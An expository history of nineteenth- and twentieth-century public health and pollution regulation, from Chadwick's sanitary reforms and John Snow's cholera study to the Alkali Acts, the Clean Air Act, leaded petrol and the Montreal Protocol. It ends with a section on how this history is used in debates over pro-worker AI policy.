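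Chadwick hoped that healthier towns would spend less on poor relief, since a labourer's death could leave his family dependent on the parish. *Eradicating the germs of pauperism* links the sanitary movement to this concern and to the unrest that produced Chartism. Chadwick blamed disease on foul air from rotting waste and wanted to flush the waste away with piped water. Much of this remedy was right, although he was wrong about the cause. But his theory also did harm in the late 1840s, when officials flushed London's cesspools into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water.

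Cholera reached England in 1831 and could kill a healthy adult within a day. It killed 53,293 people in 1849, according to *The Prevention of Cholera*, an 1896 article. Davenport, Satchell and Shaw-Taylor note in *Cholera as a 'sanitary test' of British cities* that the districts Farr identified as worst hit that year included London, Hull and Bristol but few of the northern textile towns, so cholera was not mainly a disease of factory towns. An official report had described Bristol's water supply as the most inadequate of any English town of its size.

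The London doctor John Snow argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something from the waste of earlier victims, often in their drinking water. He tested this in south London, where two companies had pipes in many of the same streets. Both had drawn water from a filthy stretch of the Thames in 1849, but in 1852 the Lambeth company moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. When cholera returned in 1854, Snow went from house to house to find out which company had supplied each victim. In the first seven weeks there were 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall company, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the Lambeth company.

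He also compared districts over time, much as researchers now do with difference-in-differences. Cholera deaths rose from 2,261 in 1849 to 2,458 in 1854 where Southwark and Vauxhall was the only supplier, but fell from 3,905 to 2,547 where both companies sold water. Neighbours in the same street breathed the same air, so foul air could not easily explain the difference.

Many doctors remained unconvinced. In 1855 a government medical committee considered Snow's explanation of another outbreak, around a street pump in Soho, and rejected it. In 1866 Farr traced an outbreak in east London to one company's unfiltered supply and came to accept that water spread the disease. Parliament had acted before the doctors agreed. In 1852 it ordered London's water companies to stop drawing from the tidal Thames and to filter river water by the end of 1855. In 1858 MPs agreed to fund a system of main sewers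 for the capital because of the stench of the river outside Parliament. Engineers had not yet finished the sewers in east London when the 1866 outbreak began.

### Acts of Parliament, loans and votes

The Public Health Act of 1848 allowed towns to set up local boards of health, which could build sewers and supply water. A new General Board of Health in London could impose a local board where more than 23 people per thousand died each year, but it could not make a town spend much. Many councils did little, and Parliament abolished the General Board in 1858. Further Acts in 1866, 1872 and 1875 turned the power to provide clean water and sewers into a duty.

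The duty alone did not get pipes laid everywhere. Chapman's *Interest Rates, Sanitation Infrastructure, and Mortality Decline in Nineteenth-Century England and Wales* compiles the yearly accounts of more than 800 town councils. By 1885, 40 per cent of towns had loans outstanding for water and 64 per cent for sewers. By 1903 the shares were 55 and 80 per cent. The figures for water understate how many towns had a supply, because some used a private company or bought water from a neighbouring town, as Salford did from Manchester.

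Councils had to borrow to build, and local taxes supplied about 60 per cent of the income from which they repaid the loans. In the 1870s the government's Public Works Loan Board lent to them at less than the market rate, and it financed almost half of what local boards of health spent on water and sewers between 1872 and 1876. The Treasury then began to worry about the growing debt. In 1879 it raised the rate on longer loans and capped each loan at £100,000, and it was slow to lower its rates when market rates fell. More than 100 of the towns in Chapman's sample borrowed from the Board in 1882, but only 21 did in 1897. The Treasury cut its rates that year, and 164 towns borrowed in 1899.

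Chapman thinks cheaper borrowing explains much of the boom in sanitary building after 1890. Councils with good credit may also have been the keenest to build, so he looked for towns that had trouble getting cheaper loans for another reason. Private lenders were wary of towns that had borrowed from the Board before 1887, fearing that the government would claim repayment first. From this comparison he concluded that falling interest rates led councils to invest more and reduced infant deaths.

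The saving looks small, though. The average interest rate councils paid fell from 4.0 to 3.4 per cent, which would cut the yearly cost of the sewers in the earlier example from 11s 7d a house to 10s 9d. Yet yearly borrowing rose from £4 million to £18 million between 1887 and 1903. Rates on new loans fell by more than this average, which includes old debts, but something besides interest rates was probably changing too.

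Szreter's explanation was local politics. In 1869, two years after working-class householders gained the national vote, Parliament made it much easier for them to vote in town elections. Politicians could then win without the votes of the small property owners who had resisted spending. Joseph Chamberlain, a screw manufacturer who became mayor of Birmingham in 1873, had the city buy its gas and water companies and used gas profits to help pay for improvements. But poorer householders also paid rates, directly or through their rents, and could least afford an increase, so a wider vote did not necessarily lead to more spending. The 1869 change also came two decades too early to explain the surge of the 1890s by itself.

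### Reservoirs, filters and chlorine

The largest towns first looked for cleaner sources. Manchester built reservoirs in the Pennine hills in the 1850s and brought water more than 90 miles from the Lake District in the 1890s. Other towns filtered river water through beds of sand, where a living film on the surface trapped most of the bacteria. A dry summer could still force a town back to a dirtier source.

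Sewers reached individual houses more slowly, because a flush toilet needs its own water supply and many houses still had none in 1911. Meanwhile, councils often replaced open pits with pails collected by cart. Most sewage went into rivers untreated. Treating it was expensive and mainly helped people downstream, who did not vote in the town that paid.

American cities had the same problem on bigger rivers. Waterborne diseases caused almost a quarter of reported deaths from infectious disease in major American cities around 1900, according to *Water and Filth*. Many cities then built filter plants. Jersey City began treating its whole supply with chlorine in 1908, and other cities followed. Chlorine killed most of the bacteria that filters missed and cost very little.

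### What reduced the deaths?

Death rates in Britain fell by almost 20 per cent between 1851 and 1900. Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine, argued in the 1960s and 1970s that the main cause was better food. Most of the fall came from fewer deaths from airborne infections, especially tuberculosis, which clean water should not affect and doctors could not yet cure. He ruled out the other causes and concluded that nutrition was the most likely one, but he had little direct evidence that it had saved lives.

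Szreter replied in 1988 that McKeown had grouped the airborne diseases together too much. Tuberculosis deaths fell, but deaths from bronchitis and pneumonia rose, although better food should have protected people against those too. Once Szreter allowed for this, diseases spread by dirty water accounted for more of the improvement, and he credited the councils and medical officers who had fought them.

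Cutler and Miller (2005), in *The role of public health improvements in health advances*, estimated how clean water affected death rates in 13 American cities between 1900 and 1936. The cities began to filter or chlorinate their water in different years, so they could use difference-in-differences. They credited clean water with nearly half the fall in total death rates and three-quarters of the fall in infant death rates. They estimated that clean water cost about $500 for each year of life saved, and that its benefits were more than 23 times its cost.

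Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. Many cities also built sewage treatment plants, set standards for milk or tested dairy cows for tuberculosis within a few years of treating their water, so the study estimated the effect of each measure while accounting for the others. Filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 per cent. None of the other measures, including chlorination, seemed to contribute to the overall fall in deaths.

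Anderson and colleagues also report that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the earlier data had been copied wrongly, and that correcting them cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant deaths by two-thirds. With only 13 cities, a few wrong numbers around the year a filter plant opened can change the result considerably.

The estimated effect of water filtration on total deaths halved when Anderson and colleagues used the same source of population figures throughout. Suppose a city records 9,000 deaths a year. If it has 450,000 people, its death rate is 20 per thousand. If the next year's population figure comes from a different source and is 500,000, the rate falls to 18, although just as many people died. A filter plant that opened that year would appear to have caused the drop.

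Cutler and Miller had already published an erratum correcting how they calculated shares of the decline. In their reply (2022), they fixed what they called unambiguous data mistakes and still credited filtration with 38 per cent of the fall in total mortality, down from 43 per cent originally. They accepted that the effect on infants was smaller. Disagreements over the infant counts are easy to settle, because anyone can check a copied number against the original. The dispute over total deaths is harder to resolve, because population estimates for the years between censuses leave more room for judgement. However that dispute is resolved, the 23-to-1 return is probably too high, because the effect on infants was smaller and saving a baby adds more years of life than saving an adult.

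English studies disagree about as much. Chapman (2019), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline, 1861–1900*, compared changes in town councils' debts with changes in death rates, decade by decade, and found that investment explained about 30 per cent of the fall in urban mortality. Towns with worse health may have invested more, which would hide some of the benefit, so Chapman also used each town's investment in the previous decade to predict its current investment. This raised the share to between 54 and 60 per cent, but the method assumes that earlier investment had no separate effect on later deaths, which he admits is questionable. He found no link between investment and deaths from violence or childbirth, or deaths in the countryside around the towns, which is some evidence that his results do not simply reflect other improvements.

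Hinde and Harris found in *Mortality Decline by Cause in Urban and Rural England and Wales* that deaths fell in both town and country, with no obvious connection to how much a place had spent. This fits better with nationwide causes, such as food or milder scarlet fever.

Aidt and colleagues doubted that debt was a good measure because it included money for trams and gasworks, and it fell as councils repaid their loans even though the sewers remained. They used actual spending to estimate the value of each town's waterworks and sewers, and matched it to deaths within the same town boundaries. These figures existed only for the 16 largest towns outside London, 11 of which had public waterworks. Between 1880 and 1909, sewers explained about 13 per cent of the fall in deaths. Sewers had no detectable effect in towns that had invested little in water, which makes sense if flush toilets need a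 good water supply.

Aidt and colleagues also tested whether earlier spending on water reduced infant deaths in Liverpool, Manchester, Salford and Leeds. It explained about 39 per cent of the fall in infant deaths between 1845 and 1884, and far less after that. The sample was only four towns, and the figures for deaths and spending did not cover quite the same areas. But the result may help explain the disagreement with Chapman. When they applied his method to the 16 large towns, they got 35 per cent with the 1860s included and about 11 per cent without them.

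| Study | Places and years | What it measured | Share of the fall in deaths explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Miller, original | 13 US cities, 1900–36 | Water treatment | 43% |
| Cutler and Miller, corrected | Same | Filtration | 38% |
| Chapman | Towns in England and Wales, 1861–1900 | All town debt | 30–60% |
| Aidt and colleagues | 11 large English towns, 1880–1909 | Sewers | 13% |
| Aidt and colleagues | 4 large English towns, 1845–84 | Waterworks | 39% (infants only) |

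### Typhoid and infant deaths

The typhoid result is much firmer. *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life* notes that the two American teams' estimates of how much filtration reduced typhoid deaths are nearly identical. In England, typhoid fell steeply in the 1870s and then changed little until about 1900, even though councils kept spending. This pattern suggests that the early supplies of cleaner water caused most of the decline.

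Typhoid, however, was too rare to explain much of the fall in total deaths. Between 1870 and 1909 it killed about 0.24 people per thousand a year in the 11 English towns, while all causes killed 21.6. A town that eliminated typhoid would have lowered its death rate by about 1 per cent.

Diarrhoea killed many more people than typhoid, most of them babies, and it spread in more ways. Flies, unwashed hands and spoiled food could all carry it, so clean water prevented only some of the deaths. In American cities, filtration reduced diarrhoea deaths among children under two by about 15 per cent outside the summer but had little effect from June to September, when these deaths peaked. In England infant mortality barely improved between 1880 and 1900, and a run of hot summers made it worse in the 1890s. The American estimate of 11 to 12 per cent is therefore a reasonable guide to how much filtration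 reduced infant mortality in cities that already had piped water, though towns that replaced a filthy supply may have gained more.

### Who got the pipes, and when

Engineers worked out how to filter water, but when people got filtered water depended largely on politics. The Chelsea Waterworks Company in London was filtering Thames water through sand by 1829. Parliament required filtration in London in 1852, and Philadelphia and Pittsburgh did not filter their supplies until after 1900.

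Public ownership seems to have mattered less than whether somebody made the supplier provide clean water. Five of the 16 large English towns still had private waterworks in 1911, and typhoid followed much the same course there as in the others. Aidt and colleagues found no link between public ownership itself and falling death rates. The money Birmingham spent on buying its water company in 1876 did not make the water any cleaner.

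Politics also affected who benefited. In the NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, Anderson and colleagues report that chlorine had no visible effect on white infant deaths between 1906 and 1938 but cut Black infant deaths by 9 per cent. They suggest that Black families were less able to afford to boil their water, or that their children were less well fed and so more vulnerable. Chlorine comes close to Weinberg's idea of a technological fix, since it protected babies without their families having to change their habits. But it reached only families with piped city water. The economic historian Werner Troesken argued that cities connected Black households partly because white residents lived almost next door and feared catching their diseases.

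## Limits and bans on pollution

A town that emptied its sewers into a river left the sewage to people downstream, and factories did much the same with their smoke and gases. Economists call a cost like this an externality because it falls on people outside the sale. Soap buyers paid for the soda in their soap, and soda makers paid for their salt and coal, but neither paid the farmer whose hedges died in the fumes from the soda works.

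Suppose a soda works could stop its fumes with equipment costing £200 a year, and the fumes do £500 of damage a year to twenty farms. The equipment costs less than the damage it would prevent, but it would save the owner nothing. The farmers could pay for it at £10 each a year, though each would do better to let the other nineteen pay. They could also sue, but if there are five works in the same valley, it is hard to show which one killed a farmer's crop.

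Governments have used several kinds of law to control pollution. An emission limit sets how much a factory may release and leaves the method to the owner, so someone has to measure the emissions. A technology standard specifies the equipment, which an inspector can check by looking, but it can hold firms to an old device after a better one appears. A ban on a product is usually the simplest rule to enforce, but the most disruptive if the product has no substitute. Where trade or pollution crosses borders, governments have also needed treaties, such as the Berne Convention on matches.

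### Acid gas and the Alkali Acts

Glass, soap and textile makers needed soda (sodium carbonate), an alkali that British firms made from salt by the Leblanc process. The first stage, heating salt with sulphuric acid, gave off hydrogen chloride, a gas that turns to hydrochloric acid in damp air. Making a tonne of soda produced about 0.7 tonnes of the gas.

William Gossage, a Worcestershire soda maker, found a way to catch the gas. According to Grace's Guide's *British Alkali Works*, he first filled a derelict windmill with gorse and brushwood and passed the gas through it with water. His tower of 1836 used a deep bed of coke instead. The gas dissolves very easily in water, and water trickling over the coke gave it such a large wet surface that almost none escaped.

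Parliament did not require anything of the kind for another 27 years. Owners had little reason to build towers, since much of the acid the towers caught was hard to sell. The Environmental Chemistry Group's *150th anniversary of the establishment of the Alkali Inspectorate* explains that lawsuits mostly failed because nobody could trace the damage to a particular works, and that serious lobbying began only when wealthy landowners lost woodland and land value. One of them, Lord Derby, chaired a House of Lords committee on the subject in 1862.

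The Alkali Act of 1863 required works to condense 95 per cent of the gas. Hawes (1995) writes in *The Control of Alkali Pollution in St. Helens, 1862-1890* that manufacturers had agreed this figure with Derby beforehand. They also had a new reason to co-operate after January 1863, when a court at St Helens, a Lancashire chemical town, awarded a farmer £11 against a copper smelter. The judge held that a victim could claim the full sum from any one of the firms that caused the damage, even if there were fifty. Courts overturned this rule in 1865, but while Parliament was debating the bill, a fixed limit must have looked safer to manufacturers than unlimited lawsuits.

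The chemist Robert Angus Smith ran the new inspectorate with four assistants. He preferred persuasion but did prosecute, and his first two cases were against St Helens firms. Most works soon met the limit, and the Environment & Society Portal's *England passes first Alkali Acts* credits the Acts with a significant fall in emissions despite several loopholes. Adoption was easy to mandate here because a cheap device already worked and inspectors could measure the gas.

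One loophole was that the percentage limit did not cap total emissions. A works producing 100 tonnes of gas a week could legally release 5 tonnes, or 10 if it doubled its output. An Act of 1874 therefore added a limit on the amount of acid in each cubic foot of chimney gas. It also required owners to use the "best practicable means" to prevent the escape of other harmful gases.

Under the best practicable means rule, inspectors decided what a factory could reasonably do given the available equipment and its cost. They could tighten the standard as equipment improved without going back to Parliament, and they could apply it to gases that nobody knew how to measure well. But the rule left much to negotiation between the inspector and the firm. In 1974 the campaigner Maurice Frankel accused the inspectorate of being secretive and too close to industry. The government replaced the rule in 1990.

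The approach could be weak without a cheap device, as in St Helens. Works there poured much of the acid they had condensed into Sankey Brook, where it mixed with liquid draining from heaps of sulphur-rich waste. The mixture gave off hydrogen sulphide, so the law that kept acid gas out of the air had also helped to cause new air pollution. People could smell its rotten-egg odour up to eight miles away.

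In 1873 the town council agreed to ban the dumping of acid, but only once manufacturers had found an arrangement that suited them, and the manufacturers did nothing. A soda maker had been mayor in each of the town's first five years as a borough. One soda maker claimed that working in chlorine gas made people unusually healthy. In 1877 the makers agreed to stop dumping acid, when they were using more of it to make bleaching powder. Then trade collapsed, and by 1880 they were releasing about as much acid as before. Smith pressed them to extract the sulphur from their waste, but the known methods were expensive and uncertain, and by 1890 only two local firms were using the best one.

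The air over St Helens was much cleaner by then, but Hawes attributes much of the improvement to the decline of the Leblanc process. The rival Solvay process, which did not produce hydrogen chloride, had undercut it, and by the mid-1890s a third of the town's Leblanc works had closed. They left more than 50 hectares of waste.

### What coal smoke cost

Coal smoke harmed far more people than acid gas did. Nobody measured the smoke in the nineteenth century, so Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated it from each district's employment by industry and each industry's coal use per worker. Smoky districts were often also poor and crowded, so instead of simply comparing them with cleaner districts, they compared places just downwind of heavy coal users with similar places just upwind.

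*Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates* (Economic History Society, 2018) reports that a large increase in coal use (one standard deviation) raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent. It attributes about a third of the gap in death rates between town and country in the 1850s to industrial smoke. It also reports that smoke cut life expectancy by more than 5 per cent in places such as Manchester, or about a year and a half at a life expectancy of 28. If this is right, even perfect sewers and water filters would have left the big industrial towns much deadlier than the countryside.

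Smoke may also have slowed the growth of the cities that produced it. *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (Hanlon 2016) compares employment growth in 31 English cities between 1851 and 1911 with the growth predicted from their industries. Where coal use rose much faster than average (again by one standard deviation), employment over two decades grew by 21 to 26 percentage points less than it otherwise would have, a loss of about half the usual growth. Smoke might have deterred migrants or made workers less productive, and the estimate includes both effects.

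A parliamentary commission had reported in 1871 that simple, cheap improvements would save a lot of coal. Few owners made them, because coal was cheap and most of the harm fell on other people. Hanlon estimates that if coal use had grown 10 per cent less, these cities would have had 1.5 million more residents by 1911. Many of those people would have come from the countryside or abroad, so the estimate measures how unattractive smoke made the cities, not how much poorer it made Britain.

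London's smoke came mainly from homes. In *London Fog*, Hanlon (2018) compared weekly deaths from 1866 to 1965 with the fogs that trapped smoke over the city. He attributes at least one in 200 deaths, or just over 39,000, to breathing this air in the previous four weeks. Heavy rain, which also keeps people indoors but washes smoke out of the air, had roughly the opposite effect on deaths, so the fogs probably didn't kill people merely by disrupting their lives. Another 78,000 or so people may have died from the smoke within the following year, but that estimate is less certain.

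### A century of weak smoke laws

Parliament and town councils passed laws against smoke from the 1840s. Fines were tiny, and a law against "black" smoke let owners argue that theirs was only dark. Some trades and all domestic fireplaces were exempt. The laws also used the phrase "best practicable means", which Mosley argues in *Clearing the air* meant in practice whatever equipment industrialists felt they could install at a cost they thought reasonable.

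Smoke control won few votes because factory smoke was a sign of jobs and most people loved an open fire. George Orwell conceded in 1945 that the open fire was "wasteful, dirty and inefficient" but found a gas or electric fire dreary by comparison. Cost mattered more to poorer families. A government report of 1946 found that heating a room continuously with coal cost about half as much as with gas or electricity. Fireplaces usually belonged to the landlord, who had no reason to pay for a new one. So although cleaner technology had been on sale for decades, and middle-class families and many factories had bought it, more than half of urban smoke still came from household chimneys.

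From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped smoke over London. The official count was about 4,000 deaths, and later research suggests about 12,000. The government at first treated the smog as a natural disaster and took seven months to appoint a committee under the industrialist Hugh Beaver. The committee recommended banning domestic smoke in towns. When Gerald Nabarro, a Conservative MP, introduced a bill to do this, the government introduced its own.

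The Clean Air Act of 1956 banned dark smoke from chimneys, though industry had up to seven years to comply. It also let councils create smoke control areas, where no smoke was allowed. Anyone could see a breach from the street. Households in these areas had to burn smokeless fuel, such as coke, or switch to gas or electricity. Beaver's committee had estimated that converting a fireplace would cost about £10, and public money covered 70 per cent of the cost.

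Beaver expected the job to take ten to fifteen years. But councils did not have to create smoke control areas, and by 1970 only twelve of the 325 authorities in the smokiest regions had finished. Another smog killed about 700 Londoners in 1962, and in 1968 Parliament gave ministers power over councils that had done nothing. London finished in 1980 and Greater Manchester in 1990. Mining towns were slowest, partly because miners received free or cheap coal as part of their pay.

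### How much the Clean Air Act did

Natural gas first hindered the Act and then helped it. Most coke for home fires was a by-product of making gas from coal. After the discovery of natural gas under the North Sea in 1965, the industry began to abandon coal gas, so coke ran short and the government had to suspend some smoke control orders. Families who had converted to coke a few years earlier had to convert again, usually to natural gas. Natural gas gave off hardly any smoke, and it eventually made coal fires unnecessary for most people, regardless of the law.

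Fukushima (2021), in *The UK Clean Air Act, Black Smoke, and Infant Mortality*, tried to separate the effect of the smoke control areas from that of other changes. She studied 58 large English towns outside London between 1957 and 1973, of which 45 created at least one area and 13 created none. Because a ban on coal fires should reduce smoke far more in winter than in summer, she applied difference-in-differences to the gap between the seasons. This removes the effect of anything that cleaned a town's air all year round, such as a factory closing.

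The smoke control areas accounted for 18 per cent of the fall in smoke. The rest probably came from the Act's rules on dark smoke, from factories and homes that gave up coal for their own reasons, and from the spread of oil, gas and electricity. The 18 per cent does not include reductions from households that converted before their area's start date, so the areas' true share is probably somewhat higher.

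Fukushima also estimated that each microgram of smoke removed from a cubic metre of air prevented 0.04 infant deaths per thousand births. Smoke fell by about 200 micrograms per cubic metre, which implies 8 fewer deaths per thousand births. In 1957, about 28 babies per thousand had died in these towns. That reduction could account for as much as 70 per cent of the decline in infant deaths there, which seems high for a period when hospital care for newborns was also improving. The calculation assumes that the smoke control areas helped babies only by cleaning the outdoor air, but a new stove also changes the heat and air inside a home.

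Fukushima, von Hinke and Sørensen (2024) used finer data in *The Long-Term Human Capital and Health Impacts of a Pollution Reduction Programme*, comparing air monitors in or downwind of the new areas with monitors elsewhere. Smoke fell at once and stayed lower for at least five years, but sulphur dioxide did not clearly change, because smokeless fuel contains about as much sulphur as coal. Babies born in the areas weighed more and grew into taller adults, though they did not get more schooling. Fukushima and colleagues allowed for councils' tendency to pick slightly cleaner and richer neighbourhoods first.

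The law caused a modest part of the national decline in smoke, but a sharp and early decline where councils used it. Natural gas would have cleared much of the remaining smoke anyway, perhaps ten or twenty years later in some towns.

### Leaded petrol

Unlike smoke, the lead that cars emitted was invisible. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the additive through a joint company, Ethyl. GM's researchers knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, but it had to be added in much larger amounts, and GM could not have controlled it with a patent.

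In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and dozens more fell ill. Ethyl suspended sales of its lead additive for petrol, and the US Surgeon General called a conference in 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the greater danger was to the public, who would be poisoned so slowly that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. A government committee studied 252 men for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research at public expense, but Congress did not fund any.

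The industry paid for the research instead. For about forty years most of it came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser. He ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from Ethyl, GM and the chemical company DuPont. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested, including farmers in remote Mexican villages. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and that the body got rid of it safely below a certain level. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they were not a proper comparison group.

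Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to measure the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe's threshold after repeatedly finding that his samples were contaminated. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had compared heavily exposed people with moderately exposed ones, so his threshold could not show what was safe.

American regulators then restricted lead in petrol for two reasons. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted to clean exhaust gases and meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, so new cars from 1975 needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to cut the lead in other petrol to protect public health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

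National surveys found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. There was no comparison group, and manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and paint, but lead in blood and lead in petrol also rose and fell together with the seasons. That persuaded many people who had doubted that petrol was the main source. From 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by more than 90 per cent.

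Poorer countries took much longer. In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still used it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide*. In 2010 Innospec, which still made the additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria sold the last leaded petrol for road vehicles in July 2021, 97 years after the deaths in New Jersey. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

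The UN estimates that the global end of leaded petrol will prevent 1.2 million premature deaths a year, though the exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a model (NDTV, *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths*, 2021). Refiners could make unleaded petrol throughout, so a lack of technology explains little of the delay in phasing out leaded petrol. But for decades, the companies that profited from the lead additive also produced most of the evidence on its safety.

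### The ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs did not catch fire or poison people, so they replaced the dangerous gases in refrigerators and were later used in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs went. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, more than ten kilometres above the ground, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. By repeating this, it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

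The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 governments signed a general convention at Vienna that set no limits, and British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about 1999 and gave developing countries ten more years. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they did soon afterwards. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs.

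The Montreal Protocol's trade measures gave countries a reason to join. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell CFCs to them or import their refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. A country that exported refrigerators lost little by staying out when few others belonged, but stood to lose most of its sales once most of its customers had joined. The measures also removed the incentive to move CFC factories to countries without controls. The Protocol's fund for developing countries helped too, since China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to it. Every country has now ratified the Protocol.

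### Did substitutes make the treaty possible?

The treaty may have succeeded because industry already had substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, began to support international limits in 1986, while European producers were still resisting them. Alternatively, firms may have developed substitutes because the treaty guaranteed a market for them. DuPont had begun research on substitutes in the 1970s but dropped most of it around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. Substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, and in 1986 DuPont said it could supply them in about five years if regulation created the demand.

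The answer differs from one use to another.

| Use | Substitutes in 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheap and already on sale | Some countries had banned CFCs in them before the treaty |
| Refrigerators and car air conditioning | Known in the laboratory, but not in commercial production | Chemical firms opened plants in the early 1990s |
| Cleaning electronics | Few that manufacturers trusted | Firms switched to water-based and other cleaners, or stopped needing to clean |
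| Fire extinguishers (halons, a related gas) | No full replacement | Rich countries ended production in 1994 and recycled old stock for essential uses |

Spray cans fit the first reading. They were still a large use of CFCs in Europe, so governments could promise in 1987 to halve consumption, knowing that much of the cut would be easy. Refrigerators and electronics fit the second, because their makers had little reason to pay more for a different chemical until they knew that CFCs would disappear. The best evidence for this is that DuPont knew how to develop substitutes but stopped around 1980, when the prospect of regulation faded. The easy first cut created a market for substitutes, which made the harder cuts possible, and governments agreed to a full phase-out as the substitutes proved effective.

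It is less clear what would have happened without a treaty. A 2009 simulation by the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been lost by 2065 if CFC production had grown by 3 per cent a year with no controls. National bans would probably have slowed that growth as the damage became obvious, so the figure is better read as an upper limit.

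### Is the ozone layer recovering?

*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that ozone-depleting gases over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if countries keep their present policies. The full 2026 assessment will appear at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, from the US atmospheric agency NOAA.

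The size of the ozone hole in a single year shows little about the effect of cutting CFCs. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). According to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026), the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of records because an unusually strong ring of polar winds kept the air cold enough for chlorine to keep destroying ozone. It would have been even larger without the cut in CFCs.

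Continued monitoring has also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that levels of one banned CFC were declining more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities took action.

Weinberg had warned that fixes tend to replace one problem with another, and this one did. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs do not harm ozone but trap heat far more strongly than carbon dioxide. In 2016 the Protocol's members agreed at Kigali to phase those down too. By 2025, 164 parties had ratified that agreement, and WMO expects it to prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by the end of the century.

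## How the industrial past is used in proposals for AI

People now cite nineteenth-century history to support nearly opposite policies on AI. Some point to the ruined handloom weavers and want governments to steer AI, while others point to the growth that followed and want governments to leave it alone. Both camps tend to choose the episodes that suit them, and they often overstate how firmly those episodes support their proposals.

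### Steering AI towards new tasks

Acemoglu and Johnson concluded from the history of the cotton industry that workers gain from machines only if the machines raise the value of labour and the workers have enough power to claim a share. With David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, they have turned the first condition into a policy programme. *Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable". An AI tool that helps an electrician diagnose unfamiliar faults would probably qualify, because she could take on jobs she now turns away, but a system that answers customers' calls without any staff would not.

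In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) expect firms left to themselves to develop too little pro-worker AI, and they blame misaligned incentives, path dependence and a widespread belief in automation for its own sake. Incentives are misaligned because a firm that automates a job keeps the wages it saves but does not bear the displaced worker's losses, while a firm that teaches its staff a new skill may lose them to a competitor. Path dependence means that developers who have spent years building systems to match people at existing tasks will find it easier to build another one than to start on something different.

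The paper considers nine policy directions, including investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property rights for workers' expertise. Taxes can lead a firm to replace a worker with more expensive software. Suppose an American firm can have a job done by a clerk for $60,000 a year or by software for $63,000. The firm also owes payroll tax of 7.65 per cent on the clerk's pay, about $4,600, but no similar tax on the software. It therefore saves about $1,600 by buying the software, even though the software costs $3,000 more before tax.

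A May 2026 summary from MIT, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, adds that even if AI creates new tasks, workers will need political and bargaining power to secure their share. The summary attributes the collapse in weavers' pay between 1800 and 1820 to the power loom, which is too simple, since most of the fall came when there were still few power looms.

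In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that he did not know what the term meant and doubted that anyone did. The history of the cotton industry gives him some support. Crompton's spinning mule put home spinners out of work but raised demand for weavers for a generation. An official judging in 1780 whether the mule was pro-worker would have had to specify which workers and over what period. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew on Gans in *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026). It argued that technology's effects on jobs are unpredictable and depend on millions of business decisions, so no federal plan can steer them.

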